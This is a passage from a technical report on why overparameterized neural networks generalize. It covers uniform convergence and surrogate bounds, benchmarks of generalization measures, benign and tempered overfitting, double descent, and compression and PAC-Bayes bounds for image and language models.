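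Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept the two-sided definition and applied it to a different function. For a learned function h and a surrogate Q, the generalization gap of h splits exactly into three parts:

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h)

A good surrogate stays close to h but retains less detail about the training set, so that uniform convergence can bound the middle term. For linear regression, the surrogate was the solution that training would have found if the labels had contained no noise.

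They also built a version of the flipped-noise example with bit strings. Their classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training strings, so its test error is tiny and uniform convergence fails. Their surrogate averages over random values for the first k bits of every training string. With 1,000 strings of 200 bits and k = 20, this discards a tenth of the information about each string, which is enough for their formula to give a useful bound on the gap of about two percentage points.

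With this approach, uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation, but other arguments have to supply the rest. In the regression example, the third term approaches σ² instead of shrinking to zero as the amount of data grows. The choice of surrogate also matters, because if Q ignores the training data entirely, the equation only states that the test error of h equals itself. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered a similar move in their own example, setting the noise weights to zero, and objected that a bound for the cleaned-up classifier does not fully explain why the original one works.

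These positive results all concern linear models or constructed problems. They refute the claim that uniform convergence can never account for a perfect fit to noisy data, but they do not give a tight bound for an ordinary deep network.

### Can loose bounds still rank networks?

The textbook defence of loose bounds was that they can still be used to compare models. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on this task, some taken from bounds and some from experiments. It trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven training and design choices with three options each. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. It trained all the networks to about the same loss.

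They scored each measure by rank correlation. A score of 1 means the measure ordered the networks exactly by generalization gap, 0 means no relation, and −1 means exactly the reverse order. A measure can score well overall just by reflecting depth, so they also averaged over comparisons in which only one choice varied.

| Measure | Overall | One choice varied at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
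| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. The sharpness measures predicted the generalization gap best, and the spectral bound predicted it worst. Networks that the spectral bound rated as more complex tended to have smaller gaps. Networks with more parameters also tended to have smaller gaps, which is evidence against the textbook defence.

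*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the averaging, because a theory that works on average can be badly wrong about particular changes. It compared pairs of settings that differed in a single choice and counted how often each of 24 measures correctly picked the one with the larger generalization gap. Across about 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings on which it was wrong every time.

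Rejecting a measure for one total failure among so many pairs is a severe test, but the measures also did poorly in the detailed results. When only depth changed, many measures failed on most pairs. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap, though some norm-based bounds rose, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. Width was hard to test because making these networks wider barely changed their test error. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

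Later work found that some measures respond to details that hardly matter. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. With small training sets, switching from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam, another common optimizer, lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Cutting Adam's step size by a factor of ten raised it back to 100,000 or more, yet test error barely changed throughout. They also proved that, in networks whose normalization layers cancel the scale of the weights, one can enormously increase the weights, and with them any measure based on their raw size, without changing the learned function at any step of training.

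Optimizers influence which solution training finds, so a good measure should arguably respond to the choice of optimizer. Zhang and Louis accept this where the choice changes the network's predictions, and object only to measures that change a lot when the predictions stay the same. One bound they tested did track test error across datasets and training-set sizes. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. Because it ignores the trained weights, it cannot explain why one way of training works better than another.

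### A limit on bounds that must hold everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound that uses only the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class can be close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all distributions. A better formula of this kind therefore can't fully fix the failures of existing measures.

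Suppose a class can produce every labeling of 1,000 images, and the learned function h fits a training set of 500 of them. In one case, h is the true labeling and the algorithm returns h whenever it fits the training data, so the test error over the 1,000 images is zero. In the other case, h is just one of the many functions that fit, and it gets about half of the other 500 images wrong, for a test error of about 25%. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so the formula must give the same number, which is off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them. The theorem generalizes this to any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples. For at least one of the two kinds of case, any such formula is off by about that much or more roughly half the time.

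This argument doesn't apply to a formula that also takes the algorithm into account, but Gastpar and colleagues prove a second limit. With too few examples to learn every function in the class, an algorithm that does well on some functions must do badly on others. If the training sets from both groups look alike, no formula can show whether the algorithm has succeeded. In one case with eleven possible labels, no formula comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

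These theorems are broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's because they cover every kind of bound, not just uniform convergence. But they average over many possible labelings, including ones unrelated to what the images show, so a particular bound could still be tight for a particular network on real photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will not regard tightness in every setting as important. They advise anyone proposing a bound for overparameterized models to state which distributions it is meant for, or which properties of the training algorithm it relies on.

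## How can a model fit noise exactly and still predict well?

Theorists can answer this question almost completely for linear regression, because they can specify both the data distribution and the training method. Each example i has a vector xᵢ of p features and a label yᵢ = xᵢ·β + εᵢ, where β holds the true weights and εᵢ is noise with variance σ². The model has one adjustable weight per feature, so it is overparameterized when p is larger than the number of training examples n. Infinitely many weight vectors then interpolate the data, meaning that they fit every training label exactly, including the noise.

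*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that when many solutions to a least-squares regression fit the data exactly, gradient descent that starts from zero and takes small enough steps ends at the one with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues had observed the same for stochastic gradient descent. Results about this minimum-norm solution explain two surprising effects. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy data exactly but still predicts nearly as well as possible on new data. In double descent, test error falls as the model grows, rises near the point where the model is just large enough to fit the data exactly, and then falls again.

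### Where the noise goes

Suppose each of 100 training examples has one useful feature with variance 1 and a million junk features, each with variance one millionth. The junk part of each input has length about 1, and the junk parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular. To fit the noise εᵢ in label i, the minimum-norm solution adds roughly εᵢ times example i's junk vector to the weights. This changes the prediction for example i by εᵢ, but changes the prediction for a new example by only about εᵢ/1,000. The 100 small changes have random signs, so together they add σ²/10,000 to the expected squared error on new data, where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

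The useful feature adds more error. Estimating its weight from 100 noisy labels adds about σ²/100, as in ordinary regression with one feature. The junk features also absorb some of the signal, which shrinks the useful weight by about 1%. The model has memorized all the noise, but almost none of it affects new predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter's flipped-noise classifier stored its training examples in the same way.

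Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition. It depends on the covariance of the features, and in particular on its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. They define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after removing the k strongest:

rₖ = (sum of λᵢ over i > k) / λₖ₊₁

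Rₖ = (sum of λᵢ over i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² over i > k)

Both ranks count the remaining directions, but the count is lower when the variance is spread unevenly among them. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1. In general, rₖ is at most Rₖ, and Rₖ is at most rₖ².

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The model learns weights in the k* strongest directions much as ordinary regression would, and hides noise in the rest. As long as k* is less than a certain fraction of n, the expected excess error caused by noise is, up to constant factors,

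σ² · ( k*/n + n/R_k* )

In the example with a million junk features, k* is 1 and R₁ is one million, so the two terms are 1/100 and 1/10,000, which agree with the direct calculation. Bartlett and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Their upper bound also has a term for the loss of signal. This term is small when r₀ is small compared with n, so the weak directions must not have too much variance in total, as well as being numerous and fairly even. Overparameterization is essential to benign overfitting in this setting because there must be many more weak directions than examples.

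### A covariance that hides noise and one that does not

The condition fails when λᵢ = 1/i². The variances beyond direction k add up to about 1/k, and the first of them is about 1/k², so rₖ is about k. It reaches bn only when k is about bn, which is more than the number of examples. The theorem then gives an excess error of at least a fixed fraction of σ², however large n becomes. There are infinitely many weak directions, but their variances fall so quickly that most of the noise ends up in directions that still matter for prediction.

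Bartlett and colleagues construct a covariance that works by starting with variances that fall even faster, exponentially, and adding the same small variance to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. With n² directions and an added variance of 1/n² in each, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as ln(n)/n. The model can fit the noise by spreading it across the many low-variance directions, where it has little effect on predictions.

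Benign overfitting has much stricter requirements when there are infinitely many features and the covariance stays the same as n grows. It can occur if the kth variance is 1/(k ln²(k+1)), but not if the kth variance is 1/k^α for any α above 1. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting typically occurs in spaces with a very large but finite number of dimensions.

The link to neural networks is indirect. When a network is so wide that training barely changes its weights, its output is approximately a linear function of those changes, so it acts like linear regression with a huge number of features. But these features do not satisfy the theorem's independence assumption, and ordinary networks change their features during training. Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which norm training minimizes. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that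 when training minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, overfitting can be benign for normally distributed data and not for other data, or the reverse.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A model may still be useful even if its overfitting is not benign. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by what happens to their expected test error as the number of training examples grows without limit.

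| Type | Limit of test error in regression | Limit in classification with K classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest possible | the lowest possible | nearest neighbours, averaging over a slowly growing number of them |
| Tempered | above the lowest possible, but finite | between the lowest possible and guessing | copying the label of the single nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | infinite | the same as guessing | regression with as many random features as examples |

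They applied this classification to kernel regression, which is linear regression on an often infinite set of features defined by a measure of similarity between inputs. If the variances fall as 1/i^α with α above 1, the test error of the minimum-norm solution approaches ασ². The lowest possible error is σ², so the covariance with variances 1/i² leads to twice the minimum. If the variances fall at least as fast as i^(−log i), which is faster than any power of i, the error grows without limit. The calculation starts from an approximate formula from statistical physics that matched their simulations.

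Because of this result, it matters less that the condition for infinitely many features is narrow. With α = 1.01, overfitting is not benign, but the test error is only 1% above the minimum. The Laplace kernel, a common similarity measure, has an exponent of 1 + 1/d when the data have d dimensions, so its excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. The Gaussian kernel is smoother and its variances fall almost exponentially. It overfits catastrophically unless training penalizes large weights.

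Mallinar and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained to interpolate show tempered overfitting. They trained a wide image network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels. Flipping more labels led to more errors on correctly labeled test images, and extra training data did not remove the effect. In their classification experiments, the error rate approached the share of flipped labels, so flipping 20% of the labels would lead to an error rate of about 20%. Giving each test image the label of its nearest training image has the same effect. Even when the true answer was the same for every input, a small network trained to fit slightly noisy labels exactly did not learn it.

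In an experiment on distinguishing 0 from 1 in photographs of house numbers, networks stopped early, at the best moment, approached zero test error as the data grew, despite the flipped labels, while networks trained to interpolation did not. In a regression experiment, test error came close to its minimum early in training, then rose once the network began to fit the noise. This agrees with Arpit and colleagues' observation that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards.

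Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly corrupted labels prompted much of the interest in benign overfitting, but they also fit the tempered pattern, because test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted. Linear theory therefore explains how a model can fit noise without ruining its predictions, but its strongest conclusion does not describe the networks that prompted it. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most, and their experiments leave open whether networks overfit benignly on some other tasks.

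### The peak and the second descent

Benign overfitting concerns a single model that is already large, while double descent describes how test error changes as a model grows from too small to fit the data to far larger than necessary. Belkin and colleagues named double descent and demonstrated it with several methods. One used random Fourier features, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. Training adjusts only the output weights, so it is linear regression on N random features.

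They trained this model on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error followed the textbook U-shape while N was below 10,000. At N = 10,000, the model could first fit every example, a point called the interpolation threshold, and its predictions were useless. As N grew further, test error fell again and ended lower than the bottom of the U. For an ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The threshold was ten times the number of examples because the network had to fit ten outputs for each digit.

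Hastie and colleagues worked out the curve exactly for the simplest kind of data, isotropic data, whose features are independent with equal variance. Let γ = p/n be the ratio of parameters to examples, and let r² be the squared length of β, which measures the strength of the signal. As n and p grow together, the minimum-norm solution's excess error, meaning its error beyond the unavoidable noise in new labels, approaches

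σ² · γ/(1 − γ), if γ < 1

r² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), if γ > 1

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Parameters per example | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Squared norm of the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Near the threshold, the fitted model does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an excess error of 1. At γ = 1 the formula gives an infinite error.

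Variance causes the peak. Suppose a model has two features and two training examples, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The true label is 0 for both, but noise turns the second label into 1. The only weights that fit are (0, 10), so a small amount of noise produces a very large weight. If we add a third feature, with the value 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, the minimum-norm solution becomes about (0, 0.1, 1), whose length is about 1 instead of 10. Extra features give the model more ways to fit the same noise, and the minimum-norm solution fits it with smaller weights, so variance falls as the model grows past the threshold.

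Bias rises at the same time. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it can capture only the part of β that lies in the n-dimensional subspace they span. For isotropic data, that part contains on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of β, so half of the signal is lost at γ = 2.

In this example, isotropic data produce a peak and a second descent, but the best larger model has a higher error than the best smaller one. Past the threshold, the error falls to a minimum of 0.75 at γ = 2, then climbs back towards 1. With half as many parameters as examples, it is only 0.25.

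### When the larger model wins

A larger model predicts better only if its extra features add information. In one of Hastie and colleagues' variants, the label depends on many features, but the model sees only the first p of them. The signal in the unseen features acts as extra noise, so adding features both reveals more signal and removes noise. Suppose the share of the signal missed is 1/(1 + γ), with the same signal and noise as before. Then no model with fewer features than examples does better than always predicting zero. With six times as many features as examples, the excess error is about 0.94, which is only slightly better than predicting zero, but the best model is now overparameterized.

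The other variant is closer to what people observe in neural networks. A few hidden variables determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Every added feature helps average out the measurement noise, so past the threshold the error keeps falling as the model grows.

Belkin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their experiments. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data exactly, and some of these are smoother. In an illustration with ten data points, the fitted function's norm, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000. The larger class helps only if training favours smooth functions and the true pattern is smooth. Neither condition can be inferred from the size of the class, because the first concerns inductive bias and the second concerns the data.

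### Varying size, training time and data in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the effect in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNets and simpler five-layer networks for images, and of transformers for translation. They also added label noise, replacing a chosen share of the training labels with random wrong ones.

With 15% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of ResNets peaked at about the width where they could first fit the training set. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more label noise, more examples or data augmentation, moved the peak towards larger models. Because the peak moves with the labels, capacity measures that don't depend on labels, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, can't predict where it will be, which is further evidence against them.

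The same pattern can appear during a single training run. With 20% label noise, a large ResNet's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. In very small networks, test error only fell. With 10% noise, the second low point was sometimes below the first.

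Perhaps the strangest result is that more training data can make a model worse. More examples usually lower test error, but they also raise the model size needed to fit them all, which can push a model that was well past the peak back towards it. Some transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 pairs of German and English sentences than after training on 4,000. For some image networks, four times as much data made no difference.

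Linear regression behaves the same way. With the signal and noise used above, a model with 1,000 features has an excess error of 0.75 when trained on 500 examples, 2.59 on about 909 and 0.25 on 2,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) calls this effect sample-wise double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues connect the three effects through effective model complexity, which they define as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches a training error of about zero. Longer training and greater width both raise this number. They conjecture that raising it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two are close. They acknowledge that the conjecture is informal. It does not specify how close the two must be for test error to rise, and they chose the cut-off for "about zero" by rule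 of thumb. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, though it is useful for describing experiments.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) disputes the claim that double descent during training comes from crossing an interpolation threshold. It argues that a network learns different features at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that the sum of these curves can descend twice if their low points come at different times. The paper shows that this can also happen in underparameterized models, where crossing the threshold cannot be the cause.

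### How much depends on label noise?

Label noise made every version of double descent stronger. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the ResNets' test error levelled off near the threshold, and this plateau became a peak as Nakkiran and colleagues added noise. Double descent over training time appeared only with added noise. Double descent over model size sometimes appeared without it, both in image networks trained on CIFAR-100 and in the translation models.

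Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the true pattern. They argue this with a thought experiment in which a fixed but very complicated rule changes some of the labels. The labels would in principle be perfectly predictable, so they would contain no noise, but a network unable to learn the rule would respond exactly as it does to random errors. The formula for Hastie and colleagues' variant with unseen features supports the same conclusion, since the part of the signal unavailable to the model enters the variance just as noise does.

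### Does the second descent come from the choice of axis?

The textbook U-curve plots test error against complexity, while double descent curves plot it against the number of parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that in Belkin and colleagues' examples outside deep learning, the meaning of "more parameters" changes exactly where the second descent begins.

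Decision trees are the clearest example. A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and makes one prediction for each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. Once the tree fitted the data, it could grow no further, so they averaged the predictions of more and more full-sized trees. Error follows a U-shape or falls steadily as leaves are added to a tree, and it falls as trees are added to the average. Joining the two curves end to end produces double descent. When Curth and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees at a different point, the peak in error moved or disappeared.

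Linear regression involves no explicit switch, but Curth and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution contains an implicit one. Past the threshold, this solution is equivalent to compressing the p features into n combinations, using the inputs alone, and then fitting ordinary regression to those combinations. The number of fitted weights therefore stops growing at n, and additional features only improve the combinations. By varying the two steps separately, Curth and colleagues could move the peak, create several peaks, or produce a second descent in models that never fit the training data exactly.

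They also propose replacing the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend on the new input. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. Averaging the k nearest neighbours gives n/k, because each prediction uses k weights of 1/k, whose squares sum to 1/k. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves in their experiments became U-shaped.

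For fixed weights, the sum of their squares is also the prediction's variance divided by σ². The new axis therefore measures sensitivity to noise, which creates the peak, so some of the folding follows from how the axis is defined. The axis also leaves out bias. In Hastie and colleagues' formula, models with γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 both have n effective parameters, but their excess errors are 0.25 and 0.75.

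Even so, the objection undermines one common reading of double descent, that more complexity first harms prediction and then helps. In these examples, adding parameters past the threshold makes the model less sensitive to noise, and in that sense simpler. The second descent is still real, because adding features and taking the minimum-norm solution does lower the error.

Curth and colleagues also suggest why statisticians had not noticed the effect. Classical work often measured error on fresh labels for the training inputs. At those inputs, every interpolating model predicts the old noisy label, so the expected squared error is 2σ² whatever the model's size, and no second descent can appear.

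They limit their claims to methods other than deep learning. It is not yet known whether the width of a neural network also combines two kinds of complexity. Researchers agree that the effect is not unique to neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots it for a ResNet and a linear model side by side.

### Regularization can remove the peak

The minimum-norm solution uses no explicit penalty on large weights. Ridge regression adds one, minimizing the average squared training error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. For isotropic data, Hastie and colleagues show that the best λ is σ²γ/r². With that penalty, the excess errors at the four ratios in the table become about 0.18, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.64. Each is lower than without the penalty, and the peak is gone. The best λ depends on unknown quantities, but choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests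 each candidate on held-out examples, gives the same error in the limit.

Tuning the penalty also changes which model size is best. In the variant with unseen features, tuned ridge regression does best with about as many features as examples, which is where the minimum-norm solution does worst. When the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the best penalty shrinks to zero in very large models, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty, just as the million junk features did when they shrank the useful weight by 1%.

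The evidence for deep networks is more mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of their effects disappear when training stops at the best moment, as their conjecture predicts, because the network then never fits the noise. However, a peak remained in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise. A penalty also has to be large enough to suppress the noise, and a fixed amount of weight decay, the network version of the ridge penalty, did not remove the peak in one of their image networks with 20% label noise.

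*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that double descent has little direct relevance to practice, where people stop training early, but that it has prompted useful work, including new complexity measures. Double descent also attracted early attention from writers on AI alignment, for example in the forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*.

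### Noisy arithmetic and language models

A more recent test used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks up to nearly 10,000 units wide on such problems, some of them labeled with wrong answers. Double descent appeared with several optimizers, noise levels and activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit). With two of the activation functions, however, test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain width, after the second descent had begun.

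Unlike these networks, a large language model can usually memorize only a tiny part of its training text, if Morris and colleagues' estimate of memory capacity holds at that scale. Such a model is far from interpolation, so its success on new text is not benign overfitting. Despite its billions of parameters, it is on the side of the threshold where the classical curve applies.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that transformers trained for translation can have a peak in test error when the dataset is small enough for them to fit. A large language model could come near the interpolation threshold in the same way if it trained repeatedly on a small, specialized dataset. Whether a model is overparameterized therefore depends on both its size and the data at each stage of its training.

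## Did the classical bounds fail, or was model size the wrong measure?

The random-label experiments ruled out useful bounds that depend only on what a network could have learned, but not bounds that depend on the function it actually learned. One such bound is tighter for functions with shorter descriptions, so even a huge network can get a strong guarantee if training ends at a function that takes few bits to write down.

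### Charging a function for its own description

The finite-class bound divides a small failure probability δ equally among all the functions in the class, but the proof does not require equal shares. Suppose that before seeing any data, somebody gives each function h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows it a failure probability of δ·P(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one function's test error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every function at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

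gap of h ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The higher a function's prior weight, the tighter its guarantee. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces a bound of this kind to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, and notes that it reduces to the finite-class bound when all the weights are equal.

The weights can come from a file format. If no complete file is the beginning of another, then weights of 2^(−length) always add up to at most 1. A description of K bits also needs a few bits to state its own length, which adds the term 2 ln K:

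gap ≤ √( (K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. For 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, it gives:

| Length of description | Bound on the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 |
| 5,000 bits | 19 |
| 20,000 bits | 37 |
| 144,000 bits | 100 |
| 32,000,000 bits | about 1,500 |

The last row is the network with a million 32-bit parameters from the start of this report, stored without compression. If the same network compresses to 5,000 bits and still fits every training label, then K ln 2 is 3,466, 2 ln K is 17 and ln(1/δ) is 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives about 0.035, and the square root of that is about 0.19. The network's test error is then at most about 19%, even though it has 20 times as many parameters as training examples.

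To compute such a bound, one trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses the network and checks the file size. One must choose the compression format before seeing the training data, because otherwise one could design a format that encodes the learned function in one bit. A poorly chosen format makes the bound loose but not false. The network's design doesn't count toward the file size, since it is known in advance.

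Unlike the VC and Rademacher bounds, this bound can differ between real and random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so nearly all labelings take about 166,000 bits to describe. A network that fits random labels perfectly can reproduce them from the images, so its description can hardly be shorter, and its bound is at least about 107 percentage points. With true labels, a much shorter description may exist. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a good measure of generalization must differ between natural and randomized data, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points out that description length does.

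A description-length bound is still subject to the limit that Gastpar and colleagues proved for all formulas of this kind. It is tight only when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen format, so choosing a format means assuming that the data contain certain kinds of pattern.

### Spreading the bet over many solutions

A PAC-Bayes bound extends this idea from a single function to a distribution over functions. Let P be the prior and let Q be a distribution chosen after training. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

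average gap under Q ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), and measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its probability on one function, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the same as before. The bound improves when many functions fit about equally well, because spreading Q over them makes the divergence smaller. Under a uniform prior over a million functions, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, if Q chooses one function. If Q spreads its probability evenly over a thousand equally good functions, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

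In a neural network, Q can be broad if small changes to the weights barely raise the training error. This may partly explain why sharpness predicted the generalization gap better than most other measures in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. But when Q is broad, the guarantee covers the average performance of networks drawn at random from Q, not the particular network that training produced.

### The record up to 2025

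In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to get non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They adjusted Q to make the bound as low as possible. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, their bounds were non-vacuous for MNIST with its real labels and vacuous for a noisy version, as expected from the counting argument about random labels.

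Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to bound error rates in 2022. They let training adjust only a short list of numbers, which determined all the weights through a fixed random rule. They then rounded and encoded those numbers. For a model with millions of parameters, they showed that, with at least 95% probability, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6%. In 2024 the same group published bounds for language models, including versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, call this a breakthrough towards large-scale analysis, but object that the bounds apply to compressed and fine-tuned versions of the models, not to the originals.

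### Describing a model by its training

Rounding the parameters is the most direct way to compress a large language model, and the best methods store each one in about four bits with little loss of performance. But the compressed file still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, however little the model has learned. Developers often scale the training data at the same rate, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The description then takes about 0.2 bits per training token at every scale, so the bound on the gap between training and test performance hardly tightens as models grow.

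In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe the training run instead of the weights. Anyone who has the starting weights, the training procedure and the training data can repeat the run and get the same model. But the training data take a great many bits to describe, and most of those bits record incidental details of wording that don't affect what the model learns.

The solution uses two models with the same starting weights, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that trains on text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using a random number generator whose seed is public. A selection rule picks one so that the chosen batches are distributed as if the teacher had generated them. The student trains on the chosen batch, and the code records only its number. A reader with the seed and the list of numbers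 can regenerate the same batches and retrain the same student.

If the student and the teacher agree completely, the first candidate works and the step takes almost no bits. In general, a step takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. The length of the code is therefore the total disagreement between the two models over training, and does not depend directly on the number of parameters or on how unpredictable the text is. For models with 100 million parameters, the code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as encoding the training text itself.

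For language models, the bound is on the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token). It depends mainly on the number of bits needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training tokens. Qiu and colleagues computed the bound for models with up to a billion parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. It became tighter as the models grew, because the number of bits per parameter fell. It was also tighter than the bound for an idealized four-bit rounding that loses no accuracy.

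They give exact figures for smaller models that predict text one character at a time. With the training data held at 2 billion characters, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Guessing uniformly among the 96 possible characters would give a loss of 4.56. When the training data grew with the model, the bound on the gap between training and test loss fell to 0.26 at 247 million parameters.

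Qiu and colleagues also used the code to compare models of different sizes at the same loss. Larger models had shorter codes, even though their parameter counts differed by a factor of about a hundred. This is direct evidence that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complicated a trained network is. They add that the larger models may owe part of this advantage to the extra computing power used to encode and decode them. In another experiment, a model made repeated passes over 100 million tokens. Its bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, as expected from overfitting to repeated data.

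The bound covers the student, after mixing its predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing to keep the loss finite. It does not cover the teacher, the model that learned from real text. The theorem bounds the student's average loss over contexts in the training text if each next token were drawn afresh, not its loss on new documents. In these experiments, both the bound and the separately measured loss on new text improved with model size.

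The bound holds if the code exists, even if nobody transmits it. Finding the right candidates would take time that grows exponentially with the disagreement, so Qiu and colleagues calculated how long the code would be without producing it, and proved that a code of about that length exists.

### Paying only for fine-tuning

Bounds are easier to obtain for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The starting model exists before the fine-tuning data do, so it can be part of the format, and only the change to the model counts toward the length of the description.

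Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a common way of improving a model's reasoning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Such models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The proof treats the random draws as an additional input, which makes each answer a definite function of the question, the draws and the change to the model. For a change of K bits, m training questions and r attempts at each question, with probability at least 1 − δ,

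true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r) · √( (K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The same description-length bound also gives a lower limit on accuracy. Their mathematics dataset has 456,285 questions, and they sampled 64 attempts per question. For a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe, the limit would be about seven percentage points below the measured accuracy. To save computing time, they measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 questions, which lowers the limit by about two more points.

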